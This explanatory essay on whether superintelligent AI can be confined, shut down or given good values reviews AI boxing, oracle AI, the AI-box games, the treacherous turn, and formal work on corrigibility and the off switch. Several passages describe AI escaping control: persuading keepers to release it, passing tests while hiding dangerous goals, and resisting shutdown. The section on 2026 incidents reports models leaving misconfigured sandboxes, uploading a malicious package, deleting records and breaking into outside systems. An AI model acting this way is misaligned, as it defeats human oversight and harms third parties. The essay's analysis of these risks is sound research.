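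The result depends on the two warnings sharing a source of error. Suppose instead that each warning independently has a 90% chance of appearing when its danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't. With the same starting odds, a civilisation with only the filter warning has about a 25% chance of survival, and one with both has about 14%, so the second warning is bad news. Miller says only that humanity should "possibly" be more optimistic. McLean and colleagues list his conclusion among their risk controls, although it wouldn't reduce any risk.

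The assumption that we face at most one danger could also be wrong. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) considers whether AI could itself be the filter. An AI that destroyed its makers and then broke down, or did not spread into space, would leave nothing for us to see.

### Why one safeguard isn't enough

An off switch might prevent a takeover by a hostile machine, but it offers little protection against the machine's owners, who would control the switch. It also does little about gradual disempowerment, since a country that runs on AI may depend on it too heavily to turn it off. Making machines obedient reduces the danger that they will be indifferent to people, but makes whoever gives the orders more dangerous. Rules that keep people economically necessary would help with gradual disempowerment, but would not stop a machine that could take what it wanted by force.

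Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Extinction and endless torture both count as the same kind of failure under this rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and finds the arguments for that assumption inadequate.

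Sotala and Gloor suggest giving a machine a fallback goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main goal, to adopt if the main goal fails certain safety checks. But if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, a rival superintelligence could try to control the machine by threatening to create suffering. They also describe Yudkowsky's proposal never to give a machine a complete description of human values, since a small error could make it pursue the exact opposite. A machine without this description would be less likely to create a hell, but it would also know less about how to create a good future.

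## Could a superintelligent machine be safely confined?

Many people's first response to the arguments about harmful goals is to suggest keeping the machine in a sealed computer, where it can't seize outside resources, until somebody has shown that it is safe. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defines the confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment where it can't exchange information with the outside, openly or covertly, without its keepers' permission. Chalmers and Bostrom both doubted that a box would hold a superintelligence, largely because of the people outside the box.

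### The leakproof dilemma

Chalmers called the ideal a "leakproof singularity". People would build the first systems in a simulated world with no way out, let them design better ones there, and watch. He then argued that this ideal is either impossible or pointless:

1. People build the machine to get something from it, even if that is only knowledge of how it behaves.
2. To get anything from it, they have to observe it.
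3. When they observe it, information leaves the simulated world and affects them.
4. They can also let the machine out, and they will be tempted to, because many of its benefits depend on giving it more access to our world.
5. A superintelligence that wanted to leave could work out what would lead them to release it.

A machine that nobody observes is therefore useless, and a machine that somebody observes already has some influence outside its box.

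The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they establish only some influence, which even a thermometer has on whoever reads it. The fifth step is the important one, and it depends on how well a superintelligence would understand people. Chalmers thought that such a machine would find human psychology easy to reverse-engineer. It might not even need to talk to people, because if it had read human texts, it could model its observers and behave accordingly.

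He concluded that keepers would have to stop information from getting in as well as out. They couldn't talk to the machine or tell it about people, and they would have to remove any hint that somebody had designed its world. But developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so even a perfectly sealed model would start out with a great deal of information about its keepers.

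Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for the first human-level systems, which might not be clever enough for the fifth step. If people disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation down while they worked on other systems. He thought switching it off might be unacceptable, because it would be a form of genocide if the systems inside were conscious.

### A machine that only answers questions

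Since some contact is unavoidable, one compromise is to let the machine only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses this kind of machine, called an oracle AI, and concludes that it would still be hard to control.

An oracle affects the world only through the people who read its answers. This restriction is weak if they follow its recommendations, and they will often want to, because an oracle is of little use if its advice is ignored. Suppose a health ministry asks how to stop an epidemic and receives a three-hundred-page plan. Officials can check parts of the plan but probably not all of it, since if they could, they would have had little need for the oracle. Once they carry it out, the oracle has affected the country nearly as much as a machine that gave the orders itself.

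Most questions also have more than one true answer. An oracle has to choose what to include and leave out, and two equally knowledgeable oracles with different aims could choose differently. Restricting a machine to answering questions limits how it can act, but its answers still depend on its aims.

Even the goal of answering accurately isn't obviously harmless. An oracle with that goal might seek more computing power, for the reasons Omohundro gave. It might also favour self-fulfilling predictions. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers will withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the prediction.

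Armstrong and his co-authors found their review of control methods generally discouraging. They recommended physical confinement in every case but didn't think it was enough. They considered controlling the machine's motives more promising, but thought it would require a better understanding of how such motives work. Still, they argued that keeping an oracle accurate and contained is a simpler problem than making an unrestricted AI safe. *Thinking inside the box* therefore concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous, partly because its owner could put even honest answers to bad use.

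### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to test the common reply that a determined gatekeeper could just say no. He played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper in a private text chat that lasted at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

According to Yudkowsky's account, he played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July. *The Manitoban* (2014), a student newspaper, describes Russell as a computer science student who had publicly doubted that an AI could persuade him. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky recalled at the time that McFadzean did so after about four hours.

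Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules only after the second game, but says he had followed the AI's rules in both games. He couldn't offer the gatekeeper real money or win by a verbal trick. The gatekeeper could refuse to let the AI out for any reason, or none, and could drop out of character, but had to keep talking.

Nobody has published the transcripts. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that he didn't want readers to look at them and decide that they themselves wouldn't have given in. Readers probably would have reacted that way, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky may have found an argument that would work on a real gatekeeper, or one that works only in a game, such as that a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously.

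He later played three more games, after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. By his account in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he won the first of these, lost the next two, and then stopped, having won three of five games overall.

The games count against the strong claim that typed words could never change the mind of someone who had firmly decided to refuse. They can't show how often this would happen. The players were a handful of people interested in the subject, and they had only money at stake. In each game, a single gatekeeper could release the AI, whereas a real project could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky's two losses aren't much comfort, since a superintelligence would presumably argue better than he did. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

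### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this for every program. Suppose somebody had a predictor that could. They could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what is predicted. The program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

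Alfonseca and colleagues then consider a simple program built from any other program T and its input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm people
```

T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. A procedure that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore always tell whether T stops, and Turing proved that impossible.

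The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to phone apps. People use apps even though, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, nobody can prove that launching one won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. To connect the theorem to superintelligence, they also assume that such a machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge disputed the theorem's implications in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It explained that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, but developers need to understand only the particular program they have written. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Developers could also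 design a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They say formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine that helped with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. This is a serious practical difficulty, but the theorem doesn't establish it. CSER also accepts that complicated programs can be unpredictable in practice.

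The theorem rules out sorting every program correctly, but a cautious keeper can still avoid ever running a harmful one by refusing whenever there is doubt. The keeper will then also refuse some harmless programs, possibly including the most useful. This is much like Chalmers's dilemma, except that usefulness and safety now come in degrees.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines what such a keeper can check. One example is the rule that a program must never open a safe. Any program that breaks this rule opens the safe at some point, so a keeper who watches for long enough will catch it. But no finite period of watching can prove that a program will never open the safe.

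Pérez-Acle's example is a program that works through the even numbers and opens the safe if it finds one above two that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. It passes tests of ten steps and of a million steps. A time limit would make the rule checkable, but for some programs an always-correct checker would need about as long as the limit.

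Such programs seem to be rare. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from adversarial cases, not typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a program that a machine writes to get past its keeper. The keeper can still use a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, as long as it doesn't have to judge every program in between.

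*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build safety into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that the system always halts, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards. Building safety in from the start makes sense, and it agrees with CSER's reply. The halting guarantee is worth less on its own, since a machine can do plenty of harm before it stops.

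### The treacherous turn

Pérez-Acle's program passes its tests without intending to, whereas in a treacherous turn, a machine passes because it understands what the tests are for.

Bostrom argued that a machine's keepers can't tell from its good behavior in confinement whether its goals are good. A machine with good goals will behave well because it wants to. One with bad goals will also behave well if it understands that its keepers will release a machine they trust and alter or scrap one they don't.

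How little they learn depends on how well the bad machine can pretend. Suppose its keepers start with a 20% suspicion that it has dangerous goals. If a dangerous machine would certainly pass every test, the suspicion should still be 20% after a thousand passes. Now suppose a dangerous machine gives itself away in one test out of ten, independently each time. After twenty passes, the probability that it is dangerous is:

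0.2 × 0.9²⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.03

The suspicion has fallen to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strongest form of the argument requires a machine that never slips. The machine must also care about what happens after the tests and recognise when it is being tested. Early systems may fail to meet one of these requirements and give people some warning.

A machine could also begin to misbehave without having planned to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but the wrong behaviour later. A model trained where obeying people always pleases them might learn either goal. If it learned the one its makers didn't intend, it would still pass every test without deceiving anyone, and would fail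 only when obeying people and pleasing them required different actions.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. One of the conditions for a treacherous turn is therefore becoming easier to meet. Good test results from such a model are somewhat weaker evidence that it is safe, although a model can recognize a test without having hidden goals.

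### Removing the motive, or buying time

If an oracle's safety depends on its motives, developers could try to build one without any. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which they would train to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

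Users could avoid the problem of the failing bank by asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist, or doesn't affect anything. It then couldn't become more accurate by frightening the bank's customers. Its training also wouldn't depend on interaction with the real world, and would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. Bengio and colleagues expect that more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution and so make it safer. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more susceptible to deceptive behaviour when trained with more computing power.

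They also want to use it as a guardrail for other machines. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Alfonseca's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the guardrail estimates probabilities and doesn't have to be right every time.

The proposal deals less well with what people would do with such a machine. A system that predicts the results of any action also helps its user choose one, and somebody could turn it back into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out whatever scores best. Chalmers had a similar worry about machines without goals of their own. He thought they could be a useful first step but unstable in the long run, because people would eventually build autonomous ones. The 2025 paper also sets out a research plan, so the safety of a large Scientist AI was still a prediction.

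A more modest defence of confinement is that it doesn't have to last forever. Even confinement that would eventually fail gives people time to study the machine. Because the machine is software, they can also return it to an earlier state, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently. A treacherous machine would have to keep up its deception through every run, without knowing which one was real.

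However, the extra time helps only if other developers confine their systems too. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and keeps its machine in a box for a year. For the second half of that year, the rival could have an equally capable machine on the open internet. The box protects people only from the first company's machine, though that company might still do some good if it used its lead to find a safety method that the rival would adopt. Both companies may also be under pressure to release early.

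### The keepers of 2026

Thought experiments about confinement usually assume a cautious keeper who knows what the system is and must decide whether to release it. No one makes this decision for most commercial systems, because developers sell them with internet access. Customers want agents that can search the web and operate other software, so a confined model would be much less useful to them.

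Developers try to isolate models for some dangerous tests, but this isolation failed several times in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment before the attack on Hugging Face. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models did the same.

All four took place in cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The models didn't have to persuade anyone to let them out, because nobody had noticed the error. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January, until August. A wider search of roughly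 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The four models behaved rather differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.
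- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. In most reruns it carried on, so Anthropic thinks this may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It considered them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it no longer accepted the models' statements that they believed this, and instead blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

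Some of the evidence for this came from researchers rerunning Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases and no goals beyond the assigned task, so they weren't treacherous turns. Mythos 5 even did harm while insisting that it was in a test, which is when a treacherous machine would behave well. But Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe, possibly because nobody had tested a similar situation. Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

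Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is a good reason to confine present systems properly, but it is little evidence of whether a superintelligence could be confined. Isolation also doesn't help when people want the model to have outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

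Anthropic also checked whether its automated monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. One type checks a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A newer type, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

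## Could people keep the power to stop or correct it?

People might still be able to switch off a machine that has escaped confinement or was never confined. With simple programs, this is only an engineering matter. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. Once a machine knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on what the machine wants, or at least on what it acts as though it wants.

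The argument about instrumental convergence implies that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sturdier off switch wouldn't be enough, because the machine could still try to talk people out of using it. The philosophical problem is to say what a machine would have to want to leave the switch alone and still do its job well.

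### Corrigibility and the size of the reward

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. They list four requirements:

- It lets people alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
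- It preserves people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other machines.

Penalties for bad behaviour probably won't produce such a machine. If a machine still has something to gain from misleading people, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for methods that the programmers' definition of deception missed. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a machine that has no reason to mislead anyone.

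They studied the problem on a small scale, in a machine with a shutdown button. The machine pursues its normal goal unless someone presses the button, after which it gets a reward for shutting down. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing its work is worth 10 to the machine, and that there is an even chance of someone pressing the button. At a cost of 1, the machine can make sure that nobody presses it, or make sure that somebody does. Its expected results are:

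| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make sure nobody presses it | Make sure somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

The machine resists shutdown if the reward is 2 and seeks it if the reward is 20. Seeking shutdown can also cause harm, because a machine that can't reach its own button might do damage to make people press it. A reward of 10 works, as does anything between 8 and 12. But this range narrows as tampering gets easier, and it shifts whenever the machine's prospects change. If the machine won the lottery, staying on would be worth much more than 10.

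### Utility indifference

One fix is to adjust the machine's reward as its prospects change. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable AI would go after the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this for the shutdown button. They add an adjustment to the reward for shutting down:

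adjustment = (what the machine expects if nobody presses the button) − (what it would otherwise expect from shutting down)

The machine then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even a little of that total to influence the decision. It still shuts down on command, because the adjustment is the same whatever it does after the press. But the repair fails in two ways.

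The machine has no reason to make sure that anything it builds will also shut down. Suppose it is writing software to run the heavy machinery on a building site, and it would take an extra minute to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. The adjustment makes up for whatever the machine would lose by shutting down badly, so it gains nothing by spending that minute. Someone could then press the button and the machine would stop, but its bulldozers would carry on. *Human Control* (2023), a paper on the same problem, deals with such cases by treating the machine's decision to obey and the actual shutdown of the machine and all its subagents as two separate events.

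The machine also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected payoff is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Its expected payoff if the button isn't pressed is therefore 10, and the adjustment raises the value of a press to 10 as well. So it builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". With more at stake, such a machine might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

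They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second fault, but they saw the bulldozer problem as central to the technique. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem, but the resulting machine acts on false beliefs and accepts bad bets. It is also unclear what "shut down" should mean for a machine halfway through a construction project. If it stops at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it takes everything down first, part of it has to keep running for days.

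### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a machine whose goal is to satisfy its user's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. When considering an action, the machine can act at once without letting the user intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide.

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the human always judges correctly, deferring means that good actions go ahead and bad ones don't:

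Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does best by deferring to the human, so it needs no special rule about the switch. It lets the human turn it off because the human's choice to do so would be a sign that the action was bad.

But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at rate *r*, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *r*) × 10 + 0.4 × *r* × (−10) = 6 − 10*r*

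At *r* = 0.4 the value of deferring falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the machine does better by bypassing the human. A machine that is 90% sure of its action stops preferring to defer at *r* = 0.1. With these payoffs, the machine defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and loses something if there is any chance that the human will wrongly refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that we sometimes want a machine not to defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

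The game shows that uncertainty about its goal can give a machine a reason to accept correction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a machine will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty. But the machine facing a human with *r* above 0.4 shows that uncertainty isn't enough by itself. More uncertainty isn't always better, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless.

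The result also assumes that developers have built a machine that cares about what the human wants, which is a large part of the original problem. And it treats the human's decision as the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

How much human error it takes before an AI stops asking for permission depends heavily on the payoffs. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Alice would lose only 5 on average from an unwanted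 booking, but 45 from a mistaken refusal. Since asking gains so little, the assistant stops doing it once there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading.

The assistant's reasoning is fine if its beliefs about Alice are sensible, but people want an off switch largely in case the machine's beliefs are wrong. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly. Neth argues that they now have to specify the machine's starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. In an example he borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. If it were confident enough that people would accept this, it might go ahead without asking.

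Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagined a machine that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but isn't sure how. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off. It is uncertain about the means and some of the details, but not about the mistaken instruction its makers gave it.

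### Three theorems and a way out

Thornley proved more general results, which don't require the machine to maximise a single measure of value. Roughly:

1. A machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. A machine with enough preferences to be useful will usually have a preference about the button.
3. A patient machine will accept a loss now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

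Most of the conditions are ones we would expect a competent agent to meet, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring better chances of a better outcome. The first theorem also has a less obvious condition, that the machine must have no aversion to tampering with the button in itself.

To illustrate the second theorem, Thornley imagines a machine that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. If two runs are the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it were indifferent between a short run with four facts and a long run with three, it would have to prefer a long run with four to the short run. So each short run can tie with at most one long run, and the machine can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care when shutdown happens.

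Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes what a machine prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down could likewise change what a machine prefers, because the request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and because a machine that respected people's wishes would not want to ignore it. Thorstad accepts that machines won't always do what we want, but thinks this is very different from causing an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

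The dog is a convenient example because nobody doubts that it is attached to its owner. The two sides disagree about whether a machine would care about people in the same way. A request is good evidence only to a machine that wants what people want and trusts their judgement, as in the off-switch game. Still, Thorstad is right that the theorems don't cover how much a machine cares for people, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a premise about it. Tests of current models cannot yet supply that premise, since the most thorough one he discusses involved no significant harm, and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance to shutdown.

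Thornley looks for a solution in relaxing the condition he calls Completeness, which requires the machine to rank any two options or count them as exactly equal. People often can't do this. Someone may be unable to choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still be unable to choose if the Paris job offers a slightly higher salary. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the higher salary would have settled it. Thornley later proposed deliberately giving machines similar gaps in their preferences, so that they would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such a machine would try to discover as many facts as it could in whatever time it had, without giving anything up to get more time.

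Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents along these lines to collect coins on a grid. According to Thorstad, the agents performed nearly as well as possible for each length of game and showed almost no tendency to choose longer or shorter ones. His main objection is that such an agent would often miss out on large benefits. If a long game offered a thousand coins and a short one offered one, the agent would still pick between the two lengths at random. Longer runs are often better because a useful machine can do more good in them.

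Some of that loss is intentional, since the proposal is meant to let people decide how long the machine runs. But it could also affect ordinary work. A delivery robot that was completely neutral about how long it ran might have no reason to brake for a lorry if all it risked was an early end to its run. Whether developers should accept such losses depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown without this neutrality, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

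### A machine that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving a machine shutdown as its only final goal. People would get useful work from it by blocking its access to a shutdown button until it had done the work. If they feared it might learn to hack, they could lock the button in a safe that could be opened only by cracking cryptographic codes. A machine that acquired this skill would use it to shut itself down, and its makers would learn that it could hack.

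This goal is also easier to define than human flourishing, and developers could train for it by rewarding the machine whenever it pressed a button. It may avoid the problem of the machine that keeps acquiring equipment to check the paperclips it has made, since a machine that has shut down can't keep checking.

The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who expected such a machine to manipulate people into pressing the button. An image generator, for example, might produce disturbing pictures until its users turned it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, because the machine is then off and its makers can try again with better obstacles to this behaviour. They could, for instance, respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown that first removes most of the machine's computing power, so that doing its job is the quicker way to get turned off.

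This works for disturbing pictures, and it would also work for many threats, since people could give in at once and lose very little. It works badly if the machine does the damage first because it expects that to be faster than asking. The machine's makers can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Goldstein and Robinson also allow that nobody may be able to design suitable obstacles for a superintelligence. The machine might also learn a slightly different goal from the intended one. If it thought of all its copies as itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure none was left running.

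### "Disobey!"

Perhaps no design can work completely. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
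- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

A car that follows orders literally is dangerous because it carries out foolish ones, and a car that takes its passenger to the gym unasked gives the passenger no say. Yampolskiy concludes that people can trade safety and control against each other but can't have both in full.

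Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness proof in mathematics. In his example, a person gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. He concludes that the machine is out of control in both cases.

The paradox shows that nothing can obey every order a person could put into words. But this is also true of soldiers, and armies control them well enough for most purposes. An off switch needs to convey only one order, "stop", which is not paradoxical. Designers could also limit a machine to a fixed list of commands, or have it answer that a paradoxical order makes no sense. The theorem about containing superintelligence had the same weakness.

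The argument against delegated control is better. Some researchers have suggested that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that it would then be serving an improved humanity that doesn't exist, whose wishes might horrify people today. It might even decide that nobody should have children. If the machine acted on those wishes anyway, present-day people would not be in control. But this argument has little bearing on implicit and aligned control, which he treats as mixtures of the two extremes without giving a separate proof for them.

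The strong conclusion also depends on Yampolskiy's demand for safety and control with "100% certainty", which he justifies by arguing that partial safety doesn't exist when extinction is possible. No technology meets that standard, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be far better than one in ten. He accepts that a system that gave up some capability for more control could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

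Yampolskiy argues, more practically, that a machine that obeys everyone will obey criminals, but one that can refuse criminals can refuse the rest of us too. Developers could avoid part of this dilemma by letting many people stop the machine but only a few direct it, though somebody would still have to choose those few.

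## Could a machine be given good values, and whose?

A machine will meet situations that its directors never thought about, and what it does then depends on its values. Chalmers expected a superintelligence's values to determine much of what happens in the world. People who want those values to be good have to choose them, find a way to instil them, and make them last while the machine improves itself or designs successors. A developer could know which values to choose but have no way to instil them, and a reliable method of instilling values would work just as well for bad ones.

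### Caring about peace, or about people getting it

Chalmers's list of values begins with human survival, human well-being and obedience to human commands. He would add many other things people care about, such as scientific progress, peace and justice. A machine could value peace for its own sake, or it could value people getting whatever they value, which at present includes peace.

A machine that valued the same things we do might compete with us for them. If it valued scientific discovery, for example, it might take over laboratories because it did better research than people.

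A machine that valued the fulfilment of our wishes wouldn't compete with us in this way, but Chalmers warned that it might fulfil our values by changing them. Suppose 100 people want a house by the sea and there is room for only ten houses. Without changing anyone's wishes, the machine can satisfy at most ten people. If it persuades the other 90 that they would rather have a flat in town, and flats are plentiful, it can satisfy everyone.

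One repair is to count only the wishes people had when the machine was switched on, so that it gains nothing by persuading them to want something else. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A machine tied to the wishes of 1800, when almost nobody thought women should vote, would ignore the later support for women's suffrage. A better machine would ignore changes caused by manipulation but respect those that come from learning or honest argument. Telling them apart requires a theory of which influences are legitimate, which is one of the moral questions the designers had hoped to leave to people.

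A short list of values isn't safe either. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a machine that maximises happiness by electrically stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. They conclude that a machine's goals must take account of all human values at once, and those values are complex, inconsistent and different from person to person.

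Chalmers thought emulating a human brain could avoid the need for such a list, because the machine would probably start with the values of the person it copied, including their faults, which we understand well. The capable systems of 2026 aren't emulations, but they learn from human writing, which describes nearly everything people have valued, including cruelty and conquest. They still have to acquire some of those values and not others.

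### Machine ethics and its critics

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical machine, including implicit and explicit ethical agents. Designers build an implicit ethical agent to avoid bad behaviour, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and uses them to work out what to do. Most work in machine ethics has aimed at the explicit kind.

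Boyles's 2018 article, one of the sixteen in the McLean review, argued for building moral reasoning into human-level agents. He feared that human values might not survive the arrival of machines more intelligent than we are, and thought that machines capable of moral reasoning, judgement and decision-making might help to preserve those values. He recognised that researchers had proposed several ways to build such machines without agreeing on one, and he thought philosophers could help because they had long studied moral agency.

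Fixed rules do badly in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital's machine must never reveal a patient's records without the patient's consent. An unconscious man arrives, and the machine follows the rule and doesn't tell the doctor about his penicillin allergy. A machine that understood the purpose of the rule would make an exception. However, letting a machine use moral reasoning to make exceptions creates the risk that it will make bad ones.

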